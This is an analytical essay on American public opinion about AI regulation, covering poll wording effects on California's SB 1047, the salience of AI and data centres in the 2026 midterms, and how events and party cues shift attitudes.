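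Offering a "not sure" option can greatly change a poll's headline figure, as two polls on California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) show. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to test them and guard against catastrophic harm. In September 2024, Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) asked 1,136 voters across the country whether Governor Gavin Newsom should sign or reject it, with no other choice, and 80% said sign. In July, the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) had asked Californians much the same question with "not sure" as an option, and 52% said sign, 14% said veto and 34% were not sure. Among the Californians who took a side, 79% (52 out of 66) wanted him to sign, which is almost the same as the national figure. The headline results differ because only the July poll counted people who were not sure.

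### The rival polls on SB 1047

One-sided descriptions can distort poll results more than a missing option can. In August 2024, shortly before the California Assembly voted on SB 1047, the state's Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, circulated a poll of voters. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported 28% in favour and 46% against. A month earlier, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, had found nearly the reverse.

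| | AI Policy Institute | Rosenblatt, for the Chamber of Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,000 Californians, 9 July | 1,005 likely voters, 9–12 August |
| What the bill would do | Make companies test advanced AI, and make them liable for catastrophic harm if they took too few precautions | Create a state agency to decide how companies can develop AI, and fine small start-ups up to tens of millions of dollars for not following "orders from state bureaucrats" |
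| Arguments for it | AI may help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the state must ensure precautions | None |
| Arguments against it | It would harm innovation, create red tape, drive companies away and hit small and open-source developers hardest; its supporters are fear mongering | It could drive companies out, along with investment and jobs |
| Support | 59% | 28% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% |
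| Neither | 22% not sure | 26% neutral |

The Chamber's question did not mention safety, the purpose of the bill. It immediately followed a question stating that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. The magazine The American Prospect, which obtained the full wording, notes that the bill applied only to developers spending more than $100 million on training a model, which excluded most small start-ups. The Chamber replied that the wording came from the bill's penalty provisions. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

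The AI Policy Institute's question is much fairer, but its publicity overstated the result. The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) announced "broad and overwhelming support". But support fell from 59% to 47% when the same respondents were asked how their representatives should vote, and 38% were not sure. Respondents were also much surer about aims than about institutions. Safety measures for advanced models had 74% support, with 20% not sure, while a new state division to oversee developers had 53% support, with 34% not sure.

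The best evidence on the bill comes from a poll whose wording was agreed by two people on opposite sides of the debate. Daniel Colson, director of the AI Policy Institute, wrote the questions for the institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation. They surveyed 1,018 likely voters in September 2024. Their description of the bill included the new state board and civil lawsuits by the attorney general, as well as the objection that the bill could concentrate power by harming open-source AI. Support was 62% and opposition 25%.

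Support shrank somewhat as respondents heard more of the debate. Asked whose arguments they agreed with, 54% chose the supporters and 28% the opponents. When they learned which politicians, newspapers and scientists were on each side, the split was 48% to 33%. The lead fell from 37 points initially to 26 and then 15. These were different questions, so respondents may not have changed their minds, but a campaigner who expects strong opposition should probably plan for the smaller lead.

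Questions at the other extreme mention no costs or objections. The national poll by Economic Security Project Action, whose sister organisation co-sponsored the bill, described tests, catastrophes and "reasonable safeguards", and found 78% in favour and 12% against. Lists of attractive measures have a similar weakness. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (July 2026) reported general support for nine regulatory steps, such as protecting employees who report safety problems and reporting urgent ones within 24 hours. The steps it describes put duties on companies and require nothing of respondents.

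Including a reason in the question can also raise support for a measure. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* found that 59% of voters opposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In the same poll, 70% agreed that Congress should not impose such a ban because it could weaken protections for children online. People who agreed with the second statement may have been thinking mainly of children.

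Together, the SB 1047 polls limit how many people can have had a firm opinion of the bill. At most 28% can have supported it regardless of how it was described, since the Chamber's poll found only that much support, and at most 12% can have opposed it regardless of the description. If the national and Californian samples represent the same public, at least 60% would have changed sides between polls or taken no side in at least one.

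But this doesn't prove that 60% had no real opinions about AI. Someone could consistently want large companies to test dangerous models and not want bureaucrats to fine start-ups. People didn't know the bill, so they had to rely on the pollster's description of what it would do. Even specialists disagreed about what it would do. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) found descriptions ranging from "light-touch" to "authoritarian". Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

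### What survives a change of wording

If most answers were improvised, a more neutral question should often produce a very different result. The proposal for a pause in AI development is a good test, because several pollsters asked about it within a few months. After an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause, YouGov tried three wordings and found 58% to 61% in favour and 19% to 23% against. Rethink Priorities then asked a more neutral question, telling respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, where one YouGov version had said more than 1,000, and that others disagreed. It found 51% in favour, 25% against and 20% neutral.

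The wording may not have caused all of the seven-to-ten-point drop. One of YouGov's three versions already included a short statement of the opposing view, and support was still 60%. When Pauketat and colleagues repeated YouGov's question between May and July, without trying to change the wording, support was at least eight points higher, at 69%. Support for a federal AI agency modelled on the one that approves drugs also varied between polls with very similar questions, from 55% in Monmouth's January 2023 poll to 70% in Rethink Priorities' April poll. Samples and dates evidently matter about as much as moderate changes of wording. In all these polls, however, supporters clearly outnumbered opponents.

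Rethink Priorities was itself cautious about this result, warning that the subject was new to most respondents and that pollsters still had to make sure they were eliciting "meaningful attitudes, rather than pseudo-opinions". In the same poll, 72% said that in daily life they worried about AI little or not at all.

An experiment can show more than a support figure by making people choose between rules. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States. Respondents read short, balanced accounts of AI's possible benefits and harms in the workplace, policing and warfare. For each setting, they saw three pairs of proposed regulations and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they would strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether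 governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Respondents can't simply agree with a statement in this format, and choosing safety means giving up a proposal that promises innovation.

Proposals for safety had a 12-point higher chance of being chosen than proposals for innovation, about four times the gap for either of the other two features. That understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so people couldn't choose between safety and innovation. In the remaining pairs, the gap must have been about 12/0.57, or 21 points, which means people chose safety roughly 60% of the time. The preference was about equally strong in all three settings, and the United States was among the places where it was strongest. It is in the same direction as this autumn's polls, but 60% is well below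 the 86% of Americans who backed independent safety standards when they weren't offered a rival proposal.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that people do not have "diffuse or fragmented attitudes" about regulating AI. This seems right for the public as a whole, but the average can't show whether it is true of individuals. Choices would split 60 to 40 if three-fifths of people always chose safety and the rest never did, but also if one-fifth always did and the rest chose at random, as in Converse's model. Other results from the experiment suggest some constraint. People who had already said that AI is a risk to society preferred safety more strongly, while left–right ideology made no difference. Since each person made nine choices, the data could also show how often the same individual chose safety in all three settings, which would be the most useful number for this debate.

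Opinions seem much less settled on who should make the rules than on what the rules are for. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that American voters preferred international to national regulation by 41% to 24% in July 2023, after hearing arguments for each. In the experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, Americans had no clear preference. Californians preferred federal to state policy by 51% to 25% in the Chamber of Commerce poll. In the poll by Colson and Ball a month later, 47% favoured California taking the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34% wanted to leave regulation to the federal government. It would not be safe to build a campaign on either Californian result.

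Another worry is that people say they support restrictions on AI because it seems respectable. Polls have found that almost half of Americans support a ban on factory farming, though most of them still buy its products. David Moss of Rethink Priorities thinks this comparison is misleading. Banning factory farms conflicts with people's daily habits, whereas a pause in AI development would require little of them, and opposing a pause carries no obvious stigma. When Rethink Priorities asked the farming question in a different form, support was closer to 15%, so a better question can show that support is weaker than it first appeared. Support for a pause remained a majority, but only narrowly.

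Rethink Priorities also looked for signs that embarrassment affected people's answers about AI, by asking what they thought others believed. In its April 2023 poll, 9% considered human extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely, but respondents guessed on average that 18% of Americans did. If anything, people may have understated their fear to avoid seeming unhinged, though they may also just be bad at guessing what others think.

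Dreksler and colleagues judge that current polls are "not particularly useful yet" for understanding how the public thinks about AI risks. That is fair for most exact percentages and for nearly all questions about particular laws and agencies, but too harsh for the broad direction of opinion, which has held up in studies with hostile co-authors and in forced-choice questions.

### Checks for reading an AI poll

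- **Read the full question and the ones before it.** The Chamber of Commerce mentioned millions of new jobs one question before it asked about SB 1047.
- **Look for "not sure" or a neutral option.** Before comparing a poll that has one with a poll that doesn't, work out the split among people who took a side.
- **Use the lead as well as the support figure.** For agree/disagree statements, see whether the pollster also asked the reverse.
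- **Work out what respondents were probably picturing.** It might have been a chatbot or a superintelligence, and its effect on themselves or on the country.
- **Find the cost.** If the question has no price, rival aim or opposing argument, expect support to fall once a campaign supplies one.
- **Find a poll by the other side.** If both sponsors get a majority for the same position, it is probably real. If they don't, compare the descriptions before the numbers.
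- **Distrust results of a few percent.** Careless answers alone can produce them.

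## Whether stated support turns into votes

A majority of people can sincerely want rules for AI without any of them basing their vote on it. Elections usually offer a choice between two candidates with positions on dozens of issues, and voters can't pick one position without the rest. Whether AI affects a voter's choice depends on its salience, meaning how much it matters to that voter compared with other issues.

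Converse argued that most citizens have no coherent belief system, but that different controversies engage different minorities, which he called issue publics. An issue public consists of the people who care enough about a subject to follow it and, in many cases, to vote on it. Its balance of opinion can be very different from that of the public as a whole.

### When a minority outweighs a majority

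Navigator Research found that 66% of Americans want more regulation of AI and 12% want less. Suppose 2% of the supporters and 15% of the opponents vote based on the issue.

- Supporters: 66% × 2% = 1.3% of all voters
- Opponents: 12% × 15% = 1.8% of all voters

Supporters of the rules lead opponents by 54 points in the poll and outnumber them 5.5 to 1. A candidate who backs the rules would still lose more votes than they gain if opponents were more than 5.5 times as likely as supporters to base their vote on the issue.

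Even these small numbers overstate the effect, because some of these people would have chosen the same candidate anyway. If that is true of half of each group, the candidate gains 0.66 points and loses 0.90. That is a net loss of 0.24 points to the other candidate, so the margin changes by about half a point, which matters only in a very close race.

The 2% and the 15% are invented, and on AI the more intense voters could just as well be the ones who want restrictions. But even people who care intensely about an issue can only vote on it if the candidates differ. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) uses the magazine's ratings of every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The average Republican and the average Democrat were close on safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security. They differed on data centres, the large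 buildings full of computers that AI runs on, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. So in November 2026 opponents of data centres had an obvious party to vote for, but people who mainly wanted safer AI often had no obvious choice unless their local candidates disagreed about safety.

### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

In 2023, under 1% of Americans named AI as the most important issue. The Seismic Foundation found in June 2025 that AI ranked low in all five countries it surveyed, and in an American poll this September AI came last of 13 issues. Shortly before the midterms, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collected newer figures from a New York Times/Siena poll and a Reuters/Ipsos poll. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) adds a figure from NBC News.

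| Poll, October 2026 | What voters chose | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, national | Most important issue in deciding their vote, in their own words | Under 0.5% for AI or data centres |
| New York Times/Siena, battleground states | The same | Under 1% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| NBC News | Most important issue facing the country | 3% for AI data centres |

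These figures may be slightly higher than those from 2023, but figures from a single month range from under 0.5% to 3%, a spread as large as any apparent growth. The lowest figures come from an open-ended question, and people may not think of AI first.

Economic concerns ranked far ahead of AI in all of these polls. In the national New York Times/Siena poll, 22% named the economy, and AI tied for 19th. Among registered voters, 84% called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). Gallup's pre-election survey put the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran at the top (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026). AP-NORC also found the economy and living costs well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). On election day, about four in ten voters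 chose the economy as the top issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, which leaves roughly 30% for all other issues combined (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026).

AI is therefore still a low priority in the sense that very few people put it first, even among those who are frightened of it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% of adults were very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Even if everyone who named AI in the national New York Times/Siena poll belonged to that group, they would be only about one in 75 of its members. The comparison mixes adults with voters, but the gap is much too large for that to matter. Knowing how concerned a person is about AI does little to predict whether it will affect their vote, which is a problem for any campaigner who hopes to win elections just by raising concern.

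But a tiny share of first choices doesn't prove that an issue is politically irrelevant. Hashim and colleagues point out that more people in the battleground states named AI than crime, gun policies or racism. Differences between shares this small could be chance, so the ranking means little, but the low shares show that even established issues in American politics can be almost nobody's first choice.

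Brad Carson, who leads Public First, a network of campaign groups that favour AI safety, argues that politics is about "stitching together intense voters", however few there are of each kind. Hashim and colleagues cite gun safety and abortion as precedents, because neither has been a top-five issue for most voters but their single-issue supporters can swing elections. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because Democrats and Republicans openly disagree about guns and abortion, so single-issue voters know which party to choose. Newsweek's ratings suggest that AI safety voters rarely have such a clear choice.

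### Top issue, major factor, deciding factor

The exit polls seem to contradict all this. Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue.

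The 56% and the 3% are compatible because a voter can name only one most important issue but can call any number of issues a major factor. Respondents who had just spent months hearing about data centres may also have been reluctant to call them unimportant.

Neither question measures whether the issue changed anybody's vote. In an invented example, Rosa and Neil score each issue by how strongly it pulls them towards the Democrat (positive numbers) or the Republican (negative numbers), then vote according to the total.

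| | Rosa | Neil |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | −4 | −6 |
| Cost of living | +3 | −2 |
| Data centres | +2 | +2 |
| **Total** | **+1 (Democrat)** | **−6 (Republican)** |
| **Total without data centres** | **−1 (Republican)** | **−8 (Republican)** |

Rosa and Neil would both name immigration as their top issue, and both might call data centres a major factor. But only Rosa would have voted differently if data centres had never come up. A poll of top issues would miss the effect of data centres on her vote, and a poll of major factors couldn't distinguish her from Neil.

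Among Republicans, opposing data centres but still voting for the party seems to be more common than switching votes over the issue. CBS News reports that most Republicans told exit pollsters they opposed a new data centre in their area, yet they still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. Most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, but a group that large and varied would probably have leaned Democratic in any election that Democrats won comfortably. To find voters whose opposition to data centres changed their vote, researchers would have to compare people with the same party, income and opinion of the president but different views on data centres, preferably using interviews from before the subject became prominent.

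The exit poll questions were also at least as much about data centres as about AI. According to Reason, voters' biggest worry about data centres is that they could raise electricity prices. Many of the 56% may never have thought about AI escaping human control.

### What the midterms can and can't show

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November by wide margins, but issues other than AI helped them a lot. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) found that a month before the election, President Trump's approval stood at 30% and 44% of registered voters saw their vote as one against him. Democratic supporters were also 17 points more likely than Republican supporters to be extremely motivated to vote.

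Observers disagree about how much AI affected the vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that it did not seem to decide people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, argue that nobody voted on AI alone but that it was probably connected to issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption. This last view fits the priority polls best, but it is also the hardest to test, because a voter angry about electricity bills will name the cost of living as the issue rather than AI.

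The case for a large effect rests partly on the records of candidates who lost, which can't show an effect unless they are compared with the records of those who won. Newsweek reported the day after the election that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost, or 87%, had pro-AI ratings, and concluded that the strongest supporters of AI were the most likely to lose. If 87% of the Republicans who kept their seats also had pro-AI ratings, AI supporters were no more likely to lose than other Republicans. Republicans lost for many reasons that year, so a useful comparison has to be between Republicans in similar districts with different records on AI.

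The clearest test was in South Carolina, where Annie Andrews unseated the Republican senator Darline Graham. Graham had received $4.5 million from the AI industry's side, and Andrews ran advertisements about "Data Center Darline". But Andrews used them to portray Graham as caring more about the president's data centre than about the cost of living, so they also attacked the senator over prices and loyalty to Trump. Democrats also won in Kansas and Texas, which had long seemed out of reach.

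AI money went to other races too, mostly through super PACs, campaign groups that can spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes the pro-AI groups as struggling to turn spending into victories. The best-funded of them, Leading the Future, lost in South Carolina, which Hashim calls the only competitive race it entered. Groups on the other side did well. Two that Gage classes as populist, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed eleven candidates between them, all of whom lost.

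The defeat of all eleven targets does not prove that the campaign group influenced the results, because such groups choose their targets, and a sensible group chooses people who can lose. If each target had an 80% chance of losing anyway and the races were independent, all eleven would lose 9% of the time. The probability is higher in a landslide, when close races tend to go the same way.

The groups that did well had also spent more than their opponents, so the result does not show public opinion overcoming money. By Gage's count, of the $72.3 million that AI-focused super PACs had spent, $44.4 million came from safety and populist groups, about 1.6 times the $27.9 million from the industry's side.

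Campaigns evidently believed that the subject could move votes. Hashim and colleagues report that in almost half of the key battleground races, the Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI and data centres in the guidance it publishes for outside groups. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising spending. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a count of more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats advertised against technology companies or data centres.

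According to Reason, operatives from both parties told the New York Post that advertisements attacking data centres were performing poorly, and Democrats who made data centres prominent in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so opposing data centres no longer set a Democrat apart. Democrats in difficult districts may also have been the most likely to try the message, because it appealed to Republicans, and done worse because the districts were difficult. The pattern is weak evidence against the advertisements because we don't know how these candidates would have done without them.

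Better evidence might come from states where data centres were already a local dispute. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But all three ran in the same national landslide. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) describes an exit poll, publicised by the environmental group Climate Power, that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters. The sponsor wants Democrats to campaign on the subject, and voters can prefer a party's position on an issue without voting for the party because of it.

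### Votes on data centres

Local ballot measures avoid most of these difficulties because each covers a single issue. Neil can vote for a Republican senator and against a data centre on the same day. He doesn't have to care about data centres more than immigration, or even care much about them, since he is already at the polling station.

Forty-one local measures on data centres were on the ballot in November, and most proposed bans, temporary halts or tighter zoning. The industry lost all but two of them by Reason's count, and all but one by Gage and Merchant's. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, put a ban on data centres into the city's charter, and voters in Perry, Ohio, imposed financial and operational limits on large operators that seek tax breaks.

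These results are the strongest evidence that Americans will act on what they tell pollsters about AI infrastructure. In a Gallup survey in May, seven in ten opposed an AI data centre in their own community. If opinion is similar in most places, opponents should win almost every local vote, and they did. A measure passes whether 55% or 95% support it, so winning almost every vote doesn't mean that opinion was near-unanimous.

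The places that voted were not typical, though, because a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where a project has already made people angry. The measures also put little at stake beyond the data centre itself and any jobs and tax revenue it might bring. A resident who uses chatbots every day and feels relaxed about superintelligence could vote for a ban because of noise or electricity bills, and someone terrified of superintelligence might vote the same way. The two would belong to the same issue public on data centres but possibly to different ones on everything else about AI, so the local results are weak evidence of how a vote on safety testing would go.

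### Influence without deciding votes

Public opinion can also affect policy before anyone votes on the issue. Legislators try to guess which of their decisions an opponent could later use against them, including decisions on issues that voters currently ignore. The political scientist V. O. Key wrote in 1961 about this "latent" opinion, which politicians fear somebody could activate. A position that 66% of voters support and 12% oppose looks safe to a legislator, while the opposite position looks like one an opponent could attack in an advertisement.

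If politicians anticipate voters' reactions perfectly, election results will show no effect. When both candidates in a race expect a backlash over data centres and promise to restrict them, voters can't choose between them on that issue. An analyst comparing the results with voters' opinions will then find that data centres made no difference, even though the public got what it wanted. The weak performance of Democratic advertisements is compatible with this account, if Reason is right that Republicans had changed their position too.

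There are signs that politicians and companies did adjust. Hendrix (2026) argues in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* that candidates now have to take a position on AI and data centres. Hashim and colleagues report that a Trump-backed super PAC attacked Democrats for their links to data centres, and that Florida's Republican attorney general advertised a lawsuit against OpenAI. They also report that the Democratic representative Greg Casar said before the election that Democrats would call the heads of AI companies before Congress if they won the House, which they did.

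Within days, technology shares fell on fears that the result would slow construction, as Irwin and colleagues report, and Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned American data-centre expansion. These reactions did not depend on AI having decided any federal race.

In the boldest forecast, Hashim predicts that Congress will pass a law early in 2027 with tough safety standards and mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models. Hashim expects legislators to be less afraid of the industry's super PACs, and expects AI companies to soften their opposition because they do not want to antagonise a Democratic Congress. Trump would still have to sign the law.

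The forecast also shows that legislators' expectations about elections can work against the majority. If legislators had good reason to fear the industry's super PACs before November, the industry was influencing them without having to win elections. The super PAC Leading the Future had raised more than $50 million by the first primaries of 2026, according to the newsletter Transformer, and money like this can deter a legislator before the group spends it. The defeat in South Carolina matters mainly because it makes that threat less credible.

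Politicians don't always give way to a popular demand. Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 even though it had a clear lead in the fairer polls. Hardly anyone was going to vote on AI safety in 2024, and the companies that opposed the bill were paying close attention. When a majority supports a policy but gives it little weight in voting, politicians anticipate its reaction only if they think its members might start to care. After November they have good reason to think so about data centres, because voters have now acted on that issue. The 2026 elections tested support for rules on the most powerful models much less directly, so the first real evidence there will be what the new Congress passes.

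## How events and party cues move people

Legislators who try to guess what voters will care about next need to know how opinion on AI changes. Everyone might become slightly more concerned, as the single-scale view implies. Some people might switch from one set of views to another, so that one segment grows and another shrinks. Or people might keep their opinions but give them more weight, in which case AI becomes more salient but levels of support hardly change.

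### What a two-point rise can hide

In surveys by the Pew Research Center (2026), 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in June 2025, and 52% were in June 2026. The table shows how 100 people might have produced those totals. The four numbers inside it are invented.

| | Concerned in 2026 | Not concerned in 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Concerned in 2025** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
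| **Not concerned in 2025** | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| **Total** | 52 | 48 | 100 |

Of the 100 people, ten left the concerned group and twelve joined it, so 22 people switched but the total rose by only two points. The totals would be the same if two people joined and nobody left, or if as many as 98 people switched. A slight rise in everyone's concern could produce only two switches, because only people just below the line between "not concerned" and "concerned" would change their answer.

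A repeated cross-section gives only the table's totals, while a panel survey also gives the four numbers inside it. The correlation between people's earlier and later answers can summarise those four numbers. It is 0.56 for the invented table and would be 0.96 if two people had joined and nobody had left.

Americans' actual answers seem to resemble the table more than the case with two switches. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in February–March 2026 and again in June–July. The correlation between their answers was 0.64 on whether AI's impact on the country will be positive or negative, and 0.55 on new data centres in their area. The comparison with the table is rough because these questions had five substantive answers rather than two. Still, many people gave a different answer after four months, even though the share expecting a negative impact barely changed.

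Some of that turnover must be noise, and a third interview would help show how much, as it did for Converse. The correlation between the first and third interviews would again be 0.64 if the changes were all noise, and 0.64 × 0.64, or 0.41, if they were all real and happened at a steady rate. People's reports of how often they had used AI in the past month had a correlation of only 0.66 between the two interviews, so opinions about AI's impact were about as stable as reports of behaviour.

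A panel also measures net change more precisely, because it compares each person with themselves. Opposition to local data centres rose by 11.8 points between Annenberg's two full samples, with a margin of error of 4.9, and by 12.5 points in the within-person comparison, with a margin of error of 3.6. The drawback is that an interview about data centres in March may make people notice news about them in April.

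### Steady totals and moving parts

Pew has the longest series on how Americans feel about AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks it down by age. The table shows the percentage who are more concerned than excited.

| | Nov 2021 | Dec 2022 | Jul–Aug 2023 | Aug 2024 | Jun 2025 | Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All adults** | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
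| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Nearly the whole rise in concern since 2021 took place between December 2022 and August 2023. Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group, which looks like a general shift. The "equally concerned and excited" group shrank by ten points and the "more excited" group by five, so people who had felt both equally probably account for much of the new concern.

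Total concern has stayed flat since then, but age groups have moved in opposite directions. Concern rose by 13 points among the under-30s and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Some people aged into the next group over those three years, but too few to explain changes this large. These figures give only a minimum for how many individuals changed their views, because opposite changes within an age group cancel out.

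Ipsos found a similar pattern in its international survey. According to the Social Science Research Council, attitudes moved suddenly between the 2022 and 2023 waves and have not shifted much since. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that the global share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, and that anxiety rose too.

American opinion on data centres has moved much faster than opinion on AI itself. Heatmap Pro asked registered voters the same question four times in a year, and opposition to a nearby data centre rose from 42% in August 2025 to 51% in February 2026 and about 75% in August 2026 (NationofChange, *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home*, 2026).

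The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months. The whole increase was in strong opposition, which grew from 31% to 44%. The same people's expectations of AI's impact did not change significantly, nor did the share who think the government has done too little to regulate AI. If general concern had risen, those answers should have moved too. It also doesn't look as if many people adopted a whole new set of views. Most likely, people formed or hardened an opinion about local data centers without changing their other opinions.

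Navigator Research's figures look more like a gain in salience. Support for more regulation rose from 60% in December 2025 (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025, *Views of AI and data centers*) to 66% in October 2026. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, a typical size, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than four points before weighting, so the rise is probably real but modest. Over the same period, the share naming AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress tripled from 7% to 21%. Most of that growth came after August, when the share was 11%, and it reached 16% in September. The October figure is level with crime and taxes but far below the cost of living, at 61%.

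The change in priorities doesn't necessarily mean that the same people now care more. Those who put AI in their top five could be existing supporters of regulation, new supporters, or people who want less regulation.

### Whether particular events caused the changes

Concern about AI did not visibly rise right after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, although commentators usually attribute the 2023 jump to that release. A Pew survey conducted from 12 to 18 December found 38% more concerned than excited, compared with 37% a year earlier in a survey that described AI in slightly different words. The 14-point rise came during the next seven and a half months, when millions of people tried chatbots, OpenAI released a stronger model and well-known researchers called for a pause in AI development.

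The surveys can't separate these causes because everyone lived through all of them, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. But the jump in Ipsos' international figures makes a purely American explanation unlikely. "ChatGPT" is a reasonable name for what happened in those months, as long as it covers both the product and the reaction to it.

The evidence that news of suicides linked to chatbots changed public opinion is weaker. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide, and other families brought similar cases. Web searches on the subject spiked, but search data only show when attention rose, not who searched or what they concluded.

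Pew surveyed people in June 2025 and June 2026, before and after the news coverage of the suicides, and found that concern among those under 30 rose from 47% to 55%. The coverage could explain the rise, since many of the stories were about young people, but concern in this age group had also risen by eight points in the previous year. The news may have kept an existing trend going, or it may have made no difference. Annenberg found in summer 2026 that 61% expect AI to harm children's safety online, but it had not asked the question before the lawsuits.

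The effect of the AI security incidents of 2026 is even harder to assess because they were spread over the year and overlapped with other news. AI's rise as a priority between August and October coincided with a call by AI company leaders for a slowdown, a presidential summit on AI and an election campaign full of advertisements about data centres. The likely direction of the effect is also uncertain, since a serious attack could make people want less AI, or more AI to defend them. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 75% were concerned about people using AI for things like cyberattacks, but 67% found AI's ability to detect such attacks appealing.

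A survey that is already under way when an event happens offers a better test. Researchers can compare people interviewed just before the event with people interviewed just after, if the two groups are otherwise alike. Keen respondents often answer early, so simply comparing by date can mislead. Annenberg's summer survey suited this method because it interviewed 652 people between 16 and 28 June and another 668 between 7 and 19 July. If a major incident had fallen in the gap, only a difference of more than about seven points between the two groups would have been informative. Detecting a two-point effect would take about 8,000 people in each group.

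Experiments can establish cause more reliably. Researchers could show a random half of a sample a report of an AI incident and compare the two halves' answers. That would measure the effect a few minutes after reading, but a campaigner also needs to know whether it lasts until election day.

The accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011 gives some idea of how events move opinion. A Gallup survey finished only days earlier found that 57% of Americans favoured nuclear energy. Other pollsters found support for new plants down sharply just after the accident, but when Gallup repeated its question a year later, the figure was again 57%. It had dropped to 44% by 2016, when fuel was cheap and there had been no new disaster. In Japan, majority opposition to restarting reactors lasted more than a decade.

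The psychologists Vivianne Visschers and Michael Siegrist surveyed 790 people in Switzerland five months before the Fukushima accident and again directly afterwards. Acceptance of nuclear power and trust in those responsible for it both fell, but trust before the accident still strongly predicted trust after it. On the whole, people who had been more trusting than others seem to have remained so.

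Fukushima suggests that a distant AI accident might affect American opinion for months rather than years, unless it had lasting consequences at home. But the 2023 rise in concern about AI has already lasted three years, perhaps because Americans soon stopped hearing about Fukushima but still encounter AI every day.

### Republicans and Democrats

Party cues can move opinion without any accident or new product. A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leader stands, which supporters may adopt as their own opinion. In a 2017 experiment, the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told random groups of Americans that Donald Trump supported either the liberal or the conservative position on various policies. Republicans tended to move towards whichever position they heard was Trump's, especially if they knew little about politics.

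The partisan gap in concern about AI closed between 2023 and 2025. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, compared with 50% and 51% in June 2025. This parity could last, or it could be a passing stage as Democrats become the more concerned party.

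Party cues may not be the main reason concern about AI changed among Democrats and Republicans. Democrats' concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president, and by only five in the next two years. Voters also change parties. If some who were unworried about AI became Republicans for unrelated reasons, Republican concern would fall without anyone changing their mind about AI.

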